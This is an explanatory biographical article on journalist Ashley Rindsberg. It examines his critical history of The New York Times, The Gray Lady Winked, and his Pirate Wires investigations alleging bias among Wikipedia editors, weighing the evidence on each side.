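# Ashley Rindsberg: journalist and critic of The New York Times and Wikipedia

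## Who is Ashley Rindsberg, and what did he do before 2021?

Ashley Rindsberg is a South African-born American writer and journalist, best known as a critic of The New York Times and Wikipedia. He studied philosophy and science and technology studies at Cornell University, and in 2003 he worked on a van that printed free books. In the mid-2000s he moved to Tel Aviv, where he wrote fiction and journalism and took a job at a communications firm. His critical history of the Times, *The Gray Lady Winked*, came out in 2021. By 2023 he was running Alitheum, a company that aimed to help readers judge how reliable news reporting is. In 2024 he began to focus on Wikipedia, writing mainly for the online magazine Pirate Wires. He later founded NeutralPOV (also styled NPOV), a Substack publication about manipulation of online information. As of mid-2026 he runs NeutralPOV and still writes for Pirate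 Wires.

His job titles vary by source. He joined Pirate Wires in October 2024 as a senior editor, and *Ashley Rindsberg*, a March 2026 copy of his Wikipedia entry, still gives that title. But Mike Solana, who runs the magazine, had already introduced him as "our editor at large" in Pirate Wires (2025). In May 2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security site, published an article he wrote with Toby Dershowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The byline gives his title as "founder and chief investigative officer of NPOV" and doesn't mention Pirate Wires, though he was still there. The biography accompanying Skeptic's *From Newspapers to Influencers*, a podcast episode from the same month, lists both posts, and Pirate Wires (2026) published a long article by him on 20 July.

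### Cornell, the Dibner Institute and the bookmobile

The best source for Rindsberg's early years is a speaker's biography from a talk he gave on 21 May 2003, Stanford's *The Internet Bookmobile* (2003). He presumably supplied the details himself, but he did so at the time, well before he had a public reputation to protect. The biography lists two bachelor's degrees from Cornell, one in philosophy and one in science and technology studies, which examines how scientific knowledge and new technologies develop and how society is involved. He focused on the philosophy of science and theories of innovation.

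The earliest job in the Stanford biography dates from 2001, when Rindsberg joined a project on the history of recent science and technology. The project was based at the Dibner Institute, a centre for the history of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The task was to digitise the paper archive of the Cornell Center for Materials Science. He also taught and tutored writing.

By the spring of 2003 he was in San Francisco, developing and piloting the Internet Bookmobile for the Internet Archive, the non-profit library that stores copies of web pages. Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, had built the first bookmobile the previous autumn. The journalist Richard Koman rode across the United States in it and described it in Salon's *Riding along with the Internet Bookmobile* (2002). It was a ten-year-old Ford minivan with a satellite dish on the roof and a double-sided colour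 printer, a paper cutter and a $1,200 binding machine in the back. The crew downloaded out-of-copyright books, printed, bound and trimmed them, and gave them away. Each copy cost about $1 to make, and the equipment cost less than $10,000.

Kahle's trip also had a political purpose. The van could print only books in the public domain, and the trip ended outside the Supreme Court, where the justices were about to hear a challenge to a 1998 law that had extended copyright by 20 years.

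*Under the Hood of the Internet Archive's Digital Bookmobile* (2003), a listener's notes from a conference session that April, puts the printing time for a 300-page *Wizard of Oz* at 20 minutes, with the printer as the bottleneck. According to the notes, Harvard spent $2 each time it lent and reshelved a book, so printing a copy and giving it away was cheaper. The note-taker wondered what the van cost to run once staff and maintenance were included, a fair question because the $1 figure seems to leave both out.

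Rindsberg subtitled his Stanford talk "Public Access to Publishing", and his emphasis differed a little from Kahle's. The van he described could scan as well as print, so a community could put an obscure text that mattered to it on the web and print a few copies. People could also print their own writing. Visitors could watch the van at work near the computer science building that afternoon.

According to the copy of his Wikipedia entry, he was in Alexandria by August 2003, helping to build a bookmobile for the Bibliotheca Alexandrina, the modern successor to the ancient library. The entry cites an Internet Archive page from that month. Other sources confirm that the bookmobile existed, but not that he helped build it. The Internet Archive lists Egypt and Uganda as places where people built and used versions of the bookmobile, and *Uganda has the Digital Bookmobile*, a November 2003 post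 on the blog Evil Genius Chronicles, credits Kahle with helping the Alexandrian library create its own.

### Tel Aviv and the fiction

In 2004 he gave up this line of work. According to Deborah Danan's *Ashley Rindsberg is the American Novelist* (Jewish Journal, 2019), which evidently follows his own account, he turned down the "offer of a lifetime", as he called it, from an unnamed San Francisco non-governmental organisation. Instead he answered a message on a sailing job board and flew to Sardinia to work as a deckhand for an owner he had never met. They took two months to sail to Greece, and from there he went on to Israel. In December 2011, after seven years there, he recalled in an Arutz Sheva interview, *Ashley Rindsberg*, that he had meant to stay a few weeks.

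Accounts of how he earned a living differ in tone. Jeremy Last, who reviewed his first book for The Jerusalem Post in 2011, wrote of "various minor jobs" and evenings spent walking the streets alone. According to CoinDesk's 2023 speaker biography, *Ashley Rindsberg*, he reported from Tel Aviv on subjects from national security to street art, then from 2010 worked as editorial director of an unnamed "top 50 communications firm". The biography's claim that he "shaped today's most influential media brands" there is promotional language typical of speakers' biographies. He also contributed to HuffPost from 2011 to 2017 and wrote for two Israeli outlets, The Jerusalem Post and The Times of Israel.

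*Tel Aviv Stories* appeared in February 2011 from Midnight Oil Publishing, the imprint that has issued all his books. The first six of its seven stories are short and grew out of his night walks, and most of their characters are poor or homeless. In "Spinoza Street", the narrator talks with an apparently homeless man whose life has been far more complicated than it looks. The seventh story, "Rivkah and Rebecca", fills the second half of the book and instead follows twin girls from a well-off family, and a neighbour's son, as they grow up.

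Reviewers were mostly kind, and they noticed the break in the middle. In *Street talk*, Last found the prose "measured and inviting", saw "much promise", and thought "Rivkah and Rebecca" perhaps the best thing in the book, but he also mentioned "some chinks in his armor". Rindsberg's Wikipedia entry quotes the praise and omits the criticism. Harrison, in *Short stories portray down-and-outers and the wealthy of Tel Aviv*, called the book surprising and guessed that the stories had been hard to order, because the last was much richer than the sometimes depressing sketches before it. Kirkus Reviews' *Tel Aviv Stories* noted an "unpromising first line" but likened the nameless narrator, who wanders the city and reports what he sees, to those of the novelists W.G. Sebald and Teju Cole.

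Rindsberg told Arutz Sheva that the six street stories express a "half exile", with one foot in the Diaspora and one in Israel, while the novella represents a more spiritually whole Israel that he would like to see. In 2020 he published *Rivkah and Rebecca* as a separate book. A story with that title and those characters had already been in print for nine years, so a list of his works can make his fiction output look larger than it is.

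When Danan interviewed him in 2019, he was also finishing a novel, *In the Heart of the Jungle*, about a young man in the New York art world who becomes the subject of a humiliating #MeToo episode and ends up in Nicaragua. He has not published it. His next published book was *The Gray Lady Winked*, and since then he has been known for non-fiction.

### How Wikipedia is written and governed

Much of Rindsberg's later work concerns Wikipedia's internal procedures. Volunteers write the articles, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, leaves the content to them. Almost anyone can change almost any article, usually under a pseudonym, and each change stays in a public history, where others can inspect and undo it. Rindsberg and Dershowitz explain in The Cipher Brief that editors who work for paying clients must declare it, but that the site relies on other volunteers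 to catch those who don't. Only established accounts may edit certain articles on contentious subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

Wikipedia's central rule on content is its neutral point of view policy, which requires articles to fairly represent the views found in reliable sources. A view that dominates those sources should dominate the article, rather than every side getting equal space, so much depends on which sources count as reliable. Academic work on the policy is scarce. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) suggests that one reason is its complexity, since researchers have to understand both how the site works and how editors define and apply neutrality.

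When editors disagree, they argue on the article's public talk page, largely by citing rules. After a shooting at a Minneapolis church in August 2025, for example, editors fought over whether the article should give the attacker's former name. Pirate Wires reported that one side cited the style rule against using names that transgender people have given up, and the other pointed out that leading newspapers had printed the name. If the argument stalls, an editor can open a request for comment, which formally invites others to weigh in. A few persistent people can settle a good deal through these discussions. One request, about an allegation against the streamer Hasan Piker, drew 11 editors and closed as "no consensus", which according to Pirate Wires meant that the allegation stayed out.

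The system at least gives people with a complaint someone to argue with. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta compares it with Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, whose entry on her contained errors. She writes that on Wikipedia she can post counter-evidence on a talk page, deal with human editors and appeal. On Grokipedia, she reported the errors to a chatbot, which took around two weeks to finish correcting them.

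Editors also keep a reliable sources list, a table of their verdicts on how far particular news outlets may be cited. It summarises earlier discussions so that editors don't have to repeat them. Conservatives object to the results. The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2025), an issue of the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors produce about their own project, covered proposals by Larry Sanger, who helped to start Wikipedia in 2001 and became one of its critics. Sanger wants to abolish such blacklists. His examples, as The Signpost quotes them, include Breitbart and the Daily Caller, which editors have "deprecated", the harshest of the ratings he mentions, and the New York Post and much of Fox News, which they class as "generally unreliable". A low rating does not prove bias, since an outlet may have earned it, but editors will find it hard to add a story that only those outlets cover.

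The Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors elected by other editors, sits above the talk pages. Pirate Wires calls it Wikipedia's "supreme court". The comparison fits because it has the last word on disputes among editors, but the committee rules on how editors behave, not on what articles say. A ruling against an editor is therefore not a finding that their changes were false. The committee can punish canvassing, which is recruiting people to sway a discussion. It can ban an editor from a single subject, which is called a topic ban, or from the whole site.

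### How language models use web text

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can take in a Wikipedia article by two routes.

The first is training. A developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, to use as training data. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and after each attempt an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment more likely. After many adjustments, the model has learned patterns, many facts and some passages almost word for word, but it has no stored pages to look up. One article is a tiny part of the training data, though other websites may increase its influence by copying or paraphrasing it. An edit made after the developer collects the data has no effect until the developer trains on newer text.

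The second is retrieval, which happens while the model is answering. Software searches the web, fetches some pages and gives the model their text along with the user's question. The model then writes an answer from that text, often with links. With retrieval, a change to an article, including a correction, can affect answers as soon as the search system picks up the new version.

Rindsberg and Dershowitz assert in The Cipher Brief that the major models are trained on Wikipedia and that Google uses it in the answers it displays. The two claims need different evidence. A link to Wikipedia under an answer is good evidence that the system retrieved the page, though not that any particular sentence came from it. Training leaves no such link, and a model's answer may resemble a Wikipedia article because both draw on the same newspapers.

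## What does "The Gray Lady Winked" argue, and how well does it hold up?

*The Gray Lady Winked*, which Rindsberg wrote before he turned to Wikipedia, takes its title from an old nickname for The New York Times. It covers ten episodes in which he says the paper badly misreported the news, and he blames the family that owns it. Most of the failures are real, and historians or the Times itself had already written about several of them. His explanation for them is less convincing, and so is his claim that they changed history.

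### The footnote about Poland

In *How The New York Times' Misreporting Has Distorted History*, Rindsberg (2021) traces *The Gray Lady Winked* to a footnote in William Shirer's history of Nazi Germany, *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich*. According to Rindsberg, Shirer mentions there that the Times "erroneously reported that Poland had invaded Germany" on the eve of the Second World War. Rindsberg recalled on a podcast, The Curious Middle's *All the News That's Fit to Spin with Ashley Rindsberg*, that the shock led him to ask what else the paper had got wrong.

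The Times's report was milder. A 2019 blog post, *New York Times reports on German/Polish border clashes, 1 Sep. 1939*, transcribes the dispatch from Berlin, headed "Border Clashes Increase". The correspondent cited "the German press and radio" as the source for the clashes. The most serious one reported was in the German border city of Gleiwitz, where, "according to the semi-official news agency", Polish insurrectionists had forced their way into the radio station and beaten the staff.

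That story was a German lie. The SS security service planned and carried out the raid, partly to discredit Poland abroad, as Sodel explains in *Prowokacja gliwicka* for Poland's Institute of National Remembrance. By printing the story, the Times gave the SS some of the publicity it wanted, and in one sentence the correspondent stated without attribution that "the Poles" had broken off the station's programme. But the Times reported a border raid, not an invasion. According to Past Daily, a site that archives old broadcasts, the Gleiwitz report ran as part of the Times's article on Germany's invasion of Poland, so readers could see that Germany was the invader. The exaggerated version has persisted, and is among the listed topics of a September 2021 Skeptic podcast interview, *Ashley Rindsberg — The Gray Lady Winked*.

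### Publication

The imprint Midnight Oil released the book on 3 May 2021. Press Release Power's announcement, *The Gray Lady Winked Reveals the New York Times's Most Shocking Failures* (2021), described it as the "first-ever comprehensive look" at the newspaper's major failures. The announcement had a placeholder, "TK pages", where the book's length should have been.

The imprint is probably his own, though the evidence is circumstantial. It has published all his books, and Kirkus reviewed the first in its Indie programme, which caters to self-published authors and small presses. The catalogue entry for Langan (2023), an academic journal's review of *The Gray Lady Winked*, places the imprint in San Francisco but doesn't name an owner. Rindsberg told The Curious Middle that publishers had avoided the book because they feared retaliation from the Times, which also controls an influential bestseller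 list. That fear is plausible, but publishers turn down books for many reasons, and Rindsberg is not a neutral judge of why they avoided his.

### The thesis

In its strongest form, Rindsberg's argument is that these failures were not accidents. One family has controlled the Times since Adolph Ochs bought it in 1896, and Rindsberg thinks the family's interests and beliefs explain what the paper got wrong. He also argues that the Times is so influential that its errors changed events as well as opinions. The publisher's description of *The Gray Lady Winked* on Lighthouse Bookshop's website goes further: "Think a newspaper can't be responsible for mass murder? Think again."

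Rindsberg argues that the Times decides which subjects matter, and that politicians and the rest of the culture take their cue from it. In his account, its journalists settle on a story with a villain and a victim, then overlook facts that don't fit. When the facts come out, the paper is slow to correct itself, so the first version survives.

Rindsberg thinks money has made this worse. He explains why in *Gray is the new black* (Schwartz, 2021), an interview in the newspaper Israel Hayom by a writer who had endorsed his book. In his account, people used to buy their city's paper because there was little else. The internet then took much of the advertising, and newspapers had to persuade readers everywhere to subscribe. "Nobody will pay a subscription for a newspaper that presents a complicated position," he said, so papers sell a fight between good and evil.

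This argument has some merit, but it is in tension with the rest of his theory. If the Times prints what subscribers already want to hear, its readers influence the paper at least as much as it influences them. Eytan Gilboa, a media scholar whom Schwartz also interviewed, makes roughly that point about the press in general. Online subscriptions also can't explain anything the Times printed in the 1930s, where the book begins. And the paper still relies on advertisers, who supplied about a quarter of its revenue in 2021.

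### Nazi Germany and the Holocaust

Guido Enderis ran the Times's Berlin bureau under the Nazis and wrote sympathetically about them. Rindsberg tells the story through Warren Irvin, a former city desk reporter who worked part-time for the paper in Geneva. Irvin also listened to Nazi broadcasts for the BBC, and he kept hearing the announcers cite Enderis's articles. He wrote to the publisher, Arthur Hays Sulzberger, to ask whether it was time to do something about the paper's "Nazi correspondent in Berlin", and threatened to go public.

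An employee advised Sulzberger that firing Enderis would in effect shut down the Berlin operation. Sulzberger kept him and warned Irvin that he might face a libel suit for publishing his allegations. In a blog review also titled *The Gray Lady Winked*, one reader points out that when the Germans locked up other journalists, they spared Enderis "because of his proved friendliness to Germany".

This is good evidence against Sulzberger, who knew about the complaint and made the decision himself. It doesn't show that he shared Enderis's politics, and the advice he received suggests a more ordinary motive: keeping a bureau open in a dictatorship. The book publisher's announcement also calls Enderis a "known Nazi-collaborator", which is a different accusation from Irvin's that he was pro-Nazi.

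It was not a new discovery either, although the announcement lists it as a "revelation". Rindsberg credits Laurel Leff, a journalism scholar at Northeastern University, whose 2005 book *Buried by The Times* devotes a chapter to the Berlin bureau. According to the Jewish Book Council's review of the book, Leff found that the bureau's correspondents "clearly offered an unapologetic defense of Nazism".

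Leff had also made the case about the Holocaust. Schwartz reports that she counted 26 front-page stories during the war on the expulsion or murder of Jews, and that only six of them identified Jews as the main victims. In June 1942 the Times put a report of 700,000 murdered Jews on page five. The episode notes of The Curious Middle give the count as "Only 6 front-page Holocaust stories in 6 years", which leaves out the other 20 and exaggerates a failure that was already serious.

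Rindsberg adds his own contrast between the July 1941 wedding of Sulzberger's daughter and the massacre of Jews that the Germans were then beginning at Ponary, near Vilnius. The next day's Times covered the wedding but not the massacre. The contrast is powerful, but no New York paper could have had news of Ponary by the following morning. His more telling point is that the Times mentioned the massacres only once in the entire war.

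The Times gave news of the Holocaust less prominence than some papers did, but it wasn't the only one to keep it off the front page. In late 1942 the Associated Press reported that the US State Department had confirmed the killing of two million Jews. Several papers ran the story on page one, according to an account from the Overseas Press Club of America, while The Washington Post put it on page six and the Times ran a shortened version on page ten.

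On motive, Rindsberg says the owners "didn't want to appear to be the Jewish newspaper". The family belonged to a German-Jewish tradition that regarded Judaism as a religion and not a nationality, and opposed anything that set Jews apart as a people. A reviewer of Leff's book in Columbia Magazine considered other explanations, such as editors' inability to verify the reports, and conceded that nobody can read the editors' minds. The reviewer still found Leff's case for deliberate downplaying "strong and convincing". Max Frankel, a former executive editor of the Times, was almost as critical in the paper's own pages in 2001, when he called its coverage the century's bitterest journalistic failure.

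Whether better coverage would have saved anyone is a separate question. The Jewish Book Council's reviewer, whom Leff entirely persuaded, thought the number of lives that publicity might have saved was "beyond our powers of imagination". Rindsberg's claim about changing history needs at least a rough estimate of that number.

### Walter Duranty and the Soviet famine

Walter Duranty was the Times's first Moscow correspondent, from 1921 to the mid-1930s. According to *To the Good of the Soviet Union* (Nechiporuk, 2025), he admired the Soviet experiment and got exclusive access to senior officials in return. He won a Pulitzer Prize in 1932 for his 1931 reporting.

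Stalin's government then took grain from the Ukrainian countryside, and demographers now estimate that 3.9 million Ukrainians died in the famine of 1932–33, according to the Kyiv Post's coverage of Anne Applebaum's history, *Red Famine*. In 1933 Duranty told Times readers that "there is no actual starvation", as quoted in an article on the book by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. He contradicted Gareth Jones, a young Welsh journalist who had travelled through the countryside that March without an official escort and reported what he saw.

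None of this is in dispute, and the Times had disowned the reporting long before 2021. In 1990 a member of its editorial board called Duranty's articles some of the worst reporting ever to appear in the paper. The Pulitzer board reviewed the prize in 2003 and did not revoke it.

Rindsberg adds an accusation against the owners. According to the description published by Skeptic, he shows that they "directed the coverup" to advance their own financial and ideological interests. That is a much bigger claim than saying they employed a dishonest correspondent and kept him on. Proving it would take evidence of an instruction from New York, or at least evidence that the owners knew about the famine and chose to hide it. Duranty had his own reasons to lie, since he would have lost his access if he had reported honestly.

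Duranty's rivals did the same. The Arts Desk's *Anne Applebaum*, a review of *Red Famine*, describes how the foreign press corps in Moscow prevailed over Jones because they feared losing their privileges. If correspondents for papers the Sulzbergers didn't own behaved in much the same way, Soviet control over access explains more than the ownership of any one newspaper does, although Duranty's prestige made his denials matter more.

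### The 1619 Project

The New York Times Magazine launched the 1619 Project in August 2019, 400 years after a ship brought enslaved Africans to Virginia. The project's essays put slavery at the centre of the American story. In the lead essay, Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that protecting slavery was one of the primary reasons the colonists declared independence.

That December, the magazine published a letter from five prominent historians who said the claim about independence was false and asked for corrections. The editor, Jake Silverstein, declined at first. In March 2020, after another historian disclosed that she had warned the magazine's fact-checker about the sentence, he amended it to say that "some of the colonists" had this motive. Hannah-Jones won a Pulitzer Prize for the essay two months later, and schools were already using the project's teaching materials.

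Rindsberg is right that the original sentence was wrong and that it spread widely before the correction, but he infers much more from it. The announcement calls the project part of a "deliberate effort to commandeer America's national story for political aims", and the Skeptic description uses the word "cynical". Yet Hannah-Jones and her editors said openly that they wanted to reframe the country's history. Readers could see the argument and dispute it, which they could not do when a correspondent in Moscow denied a famine. The essay is plainly political, but to call it cynical, Rindsberg would have to show that the people behind it didn't believe it.

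It is also the weakest case for changing history, because it was less than two years old when the book came out.

### The remaining chapters

The book also covers:

- Herbert Matthews's admiring reports on Fidel Castro
- David Halberstam and Neil Sheehan's reporting from Vietnam
- the paper's part in playing down radiation sickness after the atomic bombings of Japan
- its coverage of the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000
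- its reporting on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction
- its stories about violence by American veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan

The announcement accuses "Times correspondents" Halberstam and Sheehan of manipulation that brought down the South Vietnamese government. But at the time of the coup, in November 1963, Sheehan worked for United Press International, a news agency, and he didn't join the Times until the following year. In 2004, the Times published a note admitting that its Iraq coverage had not been rigorous enough.

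The Intifada chapter contains one of Rindsberg's clearest examples and one of his most doubtful. On 30 September 2000 the Times printed a photograph of a bleeding young man and a shouting Israeli policeman with a baton, and the caption identified the man as a Palestinian on the Temple Mount. He was a Jew whom Palestinians had dragged from a taxi, beaten and stabbed in another part of Jerusalem, and the policeman was protecting him. Schwartz says the paper took days to print a grudging correction.

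The doubtful example is Muhammad al-Dura, a Palestinian boy whose shooting the television channel France 2 broadcast that same day. Rindsberg writes that France 2 and its correspondent, Charles Enderlin, "lost the case" when they sued a critic for libel, and that a French expert had found that Israeli fire could not have killed the boy. He faults the Times for covering the ruling only in a blog post. But France 2 and Enderlin lost only on appeal, in 2008, and France's highest court set that ruling aside in 2012. The following year, the Paris appeal court convicted the critic of defamation. A libel verdict can't settle who shot the boy, but a writer who relies on the 2008 ruling should say that it was later set aside.

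### Can ten failures show a pattern?

Rindsberg chose his ten episodes because they were failures. Ten failures in roughly 90 years of a daily newspaper could have happened whether the Times was worse than its rivals, no different from them, or better. To find out which, he would need to compare how several papers covered the same events, or look at a sample of Times stories that he had not picked for being wrong.

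The evidence for a comparison is mixed. In 2016 the German historian Harriet Scharnberg alleged that the Associated Press's Berlin bureau had also given in to Nazi censorship, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2024) recounts. Other Times reporters covered the same story as Enderis. Frederick Birchall won a Pulitzer for coverage that included the burning of the Reichstag, and Anne O'Hare McCormick won in 1937 after writing about Germany's militarisation, according to The Pulitzer Prizes. An account of how the Times covered Hitler should weigh their work alongside Enderis's, although a Pulitzer doesn't prove accuracy, as Duranty's shows.

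Larger samples avoid relying on ten failures, but they have problems too. In September 2026 Jewish News reported on a Yale professor's analysis of 1,559 Times articles about Gaza, which found that they mentioned Israel more than three times as often as Hamas. The Times rejected the conclusion that its coverage was skewed, and a count of mentions is a crude measure of bias.

Rindsberg's explanation also shifts from chapter to chapter. He attributes the Holocaust coverage to the owners' fear of seeming too Jewish, Duranty's reporting to money and ideology, and the present coverage of Israel to what subscribers want to read. The errors he describes favoured Hitler, Stalin and Castro, but also the American government on radiation and Iraq. An explanation broad enough to cover all of these would cover almost any mistake a newspaper might make. It would be more convincing if Rindsberg had said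 which mistakes it ruled out.

On the podcast he defended his focus on the Times by arguing that it is unlike any other media institution, with about 600 million monthly users. That's a good reason to study its errors, but it doesn't show whether the paper makes more of them than other outlets do, or why.

### Reception

The endorsements came mostly from people who already disliked the Times. The best known, which the bookseller Powell's prints in full, is from the journalist Glenn Greenwald. He wrote that the paper gets too little scrutiny because it can affect journalists' careers, and that "any book that casts a critical eye" on its history performs a valuable service. He was praising the undertaking, and his praise would apply equally to a rival book with different conclusions. Daniel Pipes, president of the Middle East Forum, also endorsed the book's explanation, attributing the paper's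 record to the owners' "capitalist guilt, Jewish self-hatred" and ambition.

Independent readers were less enthusiastic. In a blog review also titled *The Gray Lady Winked*, McGowan (2022) gave the book three out of five. He thought it might be the best single treatment of the *Times*'s errors, but found the chapters too short for such complicated subjects and suspected that the real aim was to discredit the paper's reporting on Israel. He also pointed out that many American Jews played down their origins in the 1940s, including Hollywood figures whose backgrounds were very different from the Sulzbergers', which weakens the idea that the family's particular beliefs were to blame. The blogger who noted Enderis's privileges found the book's account of media companies' incentives memorable, but sensed that Rindsberg had started from his conclusion. The blogger also presumed that other papers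 were not much better.

Neil Lewis, a former Times reporter, had already answered critics of the paper's Israel coverage in *The Times and the Jews* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2012). He argued that those who thought the paper unfair to Israel were wrong, and recalled that when a senior Times editor toured Arab countries in 1974, people there complained that it favoured Israel. Complaints from both sides make it harder to explain the coverage simply by the owners' hostility, though they don't prove that the coverage is fair.

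Sheldon Kirshner, in a Times of Israel blog, called Rindsberg's indictment unfair. Max Hunder was kinder in the Kyiv Post in May 2021. He called the main body of the book "factual and well-researched" and a reasonable case for the prosecution, which seems about right, since the book argues one side. But he was bothered by the preface, written by Mark Crispin Miller, a controversial professor of media studies at New York University. Rindsberg replied that he had included Miller because the book was about media narratives.

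## How did he come to investigate Wikipedia, and what did he find?

Rindsberg wrote about the press for the three years after his Times book, and that work led him to Wikipedia. He moved from Israel to London in 2022 and wrote for the British opinion site UnHerd and for The Telegraph. His subjects included the origin of Covid-19, and he argued that journalists had distorted the scientific debate by dismissing a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory.

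In *What's Up with Wikipedia?*, a November 2024 interview with The Atlas Society, a group that promotes the ideas of the novelist Ayn Rand, he said Wikipedia interested him because of its prominence on Google. He estimated that at least 80% of searches for a topic return a Wikipedia article first, so a few people who control an article can reach millions. He said "nobody would care" about Wikipedia if readers had to go to the second or third page of results to find it.

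The argument resembles the one in his book, that a trusted institution settles on a version of events and everyone else repeats it. But the Times has owners and named reporters, while most of Wikipedia's editors are anonymous volunteers, so their motives are much harder to establish. Rindsberg told the Atlas Society that "for all we know" they have hidden ties to other interests, but that possibility isn't evidence that they do.

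Most of his Wikipedia work appeared in Pirate Wires, an online magazine about technology, politics and culture. Its founder and editor, Mike Solana, also works at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Rindsberg was a contributor before he joined the staff in October 2024. Solana considers Wikipedia part of what he calls the "information beat", along with search results, Reddit's moderation rules and dictionary definitions.

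### The August 2024 articles

Rindsberg's first big Wikipedia article, "How the Regime Captured Wikipedia", was about the Wikimedia Foundation. Summarising it for the Atlas Society, he said the Foundation's leaders saw Donald Trump's 2016 victory as a threat and began to treat information as a source of power. Under Katherine Maher, then its chief executive, the Foundation formed close ties with Tides, a progressive grant-making organisation. It placed its endowment, which had a $100 million target, with Tides and hired Tides's general counsel. In the same period, he said, Google's gifts to Tides jumped to between $40 million and $90 million a year, though Google usually gave a non-profit one or two million.

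Rindsberg implies that Google was paying for Wikipedia's change of direction. But he has only the timing to connect Google's gifts with Wikipedia because, as he explained himself, Tides lets donors give money without the public learning who receives it. The timing is imperfect too, since the Foundation announced the endowment in January 2016, ten months before Trump won. The Foundation also doesn't write Wikipedia's articles.

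The second article, *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* (Rindsberg, 29 August 2024), is better because it deals with how editors decide what to include. It starts from the reliable sources list. Editors restate what the approved outlets reported in the encyclopedia's own voice, so readers see as fact what a newspaper reader would have seen as one paper's account. Rindsberg calls Wikipedia "a wrapper for mainstream media reporting". If the approved outlets lean left, the articles will too, even if every editor follows the rules.

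He then goes through the ratings. In August 2024, editors rated most of the large American news organisations as generally reliable, along with left-wing magazines such as Jacobin and The Nation. They rated The Federalist, the Washington Free Beacon and much of Fox News as generally unreliable. He found only two American conservative outlets with the top rating, The Wall Street Journal and The Weekly Standard. China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, had a middling "no consensus" rating, higher than that of most American conservative outlets.

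His main example is Kamala Harris. On 24 July 2024, three days after Joe Biden left the presidential race, a Wikipedia list of White House "czars" included her as border czar. The next day an editor removed her. Others pointed out that somebody had added her only the day before, presumably for political reasons too. By then Axios was reporting that she had never held the title, although it had called her border czar in 2021.

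Rindsberg conceded to the Atlas Society that this decision "could go either way", but complained that close calls tend to favor the Democrats. He may well be right, but a few examples can't establish it. He would need a sample of close calls that he hadn't picked for their outcome. His book on the Times also lacked such a sample.

Rindsberg does cite broader evidence from David Rozado, a researcher who specialises in measuring bias. Rozado found that Wikipedia articles tend to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians in more positive language than right-leaning ones. Of the ten news outlets that Wikipedia describes most positively, seven lean left, and eight of the ten it describes most negatively are conservative. These findings fit Rindsberg's theory, but they would also fit if the conservative outlets had made more mistakes, and he never compares the outlets' error rates. He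 begins explaining why the list matters with the words "regardless of its accuracy", but the ratings are supposed to measure accuracy.

He is less careful about where the list came from. One editor created it in 2018 without a vote, and its first version gave only The New York Times the top rating. In the interview, Rindsberg said this editor "just wrote down who he liked" and gave the Daily Mail's low rating as an example. But Wikipedia's editors had decided against the Daily Mail in a public discussion in February 2017, a year before the list existed.

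The same editor had a long argument with another editor, who thought the articles on Trump were biased, and he asked for her to be banned from editing about American politics. Complainants are supposed to give two or three examples of misconduct, but he gave close to 100. He accused her of "gaslighting" by repeatedly discrediting reliable sources, under a guideline he had written himself. An administrator imposed the topic ban nine minutes after she posted her defence. The Arbitration Committee later overturned it on appeal, though few newcomers would have persisted that long.

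### The 40 editors

Pirate Wires published Rindsberg's best-known investigation, *How Wikipedia’s Pro-Hamas Editors Hijacked the Israel-Palestine Narrative*, on 24 October 2024. He alleged that around 40 editors, most of them veterans, had led a coordinated campaign over about four years to delegitimise Israel, show radical Islamist groups in a favourable light and present fringe academic views as mainstream. He said the campaign intensified after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the group had also deleted material about human rights abuses by Iranian officials.

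Rindsberg decided who belonged to the group. In interviews he said its members shared a view of the conflict, worked on the same articles and supported one another in arguments, usually in twos and threes. He believes they varied these combinations so that administrators wouldn't notice.

He put their output at about 850,000 edits to nearly 10,000 articles, or roughly 21,000 edits per person. Other writers have often repeated the total, but it is weak evidence of bias because an edit is any saved change, whether it deletes a paragraph or fixes a comma.

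The total also seems to include edits from outside the alleged campaign. The Atlas Society's host, citing Rindsberg's article, said that two of the editors had made 15,000 and 12,000 edits on the subject in three years. If all 40 had matched the busier of the two for four years, they would have made 800,000 edits, still less than the total. Unless those two made unusually few edits for the group, the count must include many older ones. Later versions of the claim are less accurate. JNS's *When it comes to Israel and the Jews* credits Rindsberg with finding "millions of edits".

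Individual edits are better evidence of slant. Six weeks after the October 7 attack, one of the editors removed a mention of Hamas's 1988 charter, which calls for Israel's destruction, from the article on Hamas. The removal is hard to defend. Hamas published a new statement of principles in 2017, but that is a reason to mention both documents.

According to *Wikipedia’s Quiet Revolution*, Weiss's report in the Jewish newspaper The Algemeiner, an editor of the article "Jews" also cut the phrase "Land of Israel" from a key sentence about the origin of the Jewish people. The short description shown in search results had called Jews an ethnoreligious group and a "nation from the Levant", until an edit replaced "nation" with "cultural community". Rindsberg commented that nations, unlike cultural communities, may claim a state, and he is right that this small change matters.

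Some of his evidence is much weaker. He pointed out that typing "Zionism" into Wikipedia's search box brought up suggestions such as "Zionism in the Age of the Dictators" and "Zionism from the Standpoint of its Victims", which are the titles of a book and an essay. A search box that completes titles will suggest these to anyone who types their first word, and an encyclopedia can have an article on a polemic without endorsing it.

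### Coordination or shared opinion?

The example that comes closest to showing coordination is an April 2021 argument over the Wikipedia article on Amin al-Husseini, the Palestinian leader and Grand Mufti of Jerusalem who collaborated with Hitler. Rindsberg describes it in a passage that Mosby (2024), a user of the forum Democratic Underground, reposted under the original title of Rindsberg's article. According to Rindsberg, a new editor wanted to add a photograph of al-Husseini touring a Nazi concentration camp, and three veteran editors opposed it. One accused the newcomer of trolling, another questioned where the photograph had come from, and the third supported the second. They took turns replying over several days until the newcomer gave up.

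The veterans plainly wore him down, but the same would have happened if three people with similar opinions had each seen the discussion and disagreed with him. Every Wikipedia editor has a watchlist, which shows recent changes to the articles they choose to follow. People who care about the same subject will therefore keep meeting on the same pages, usually on the same side, without any private contact.

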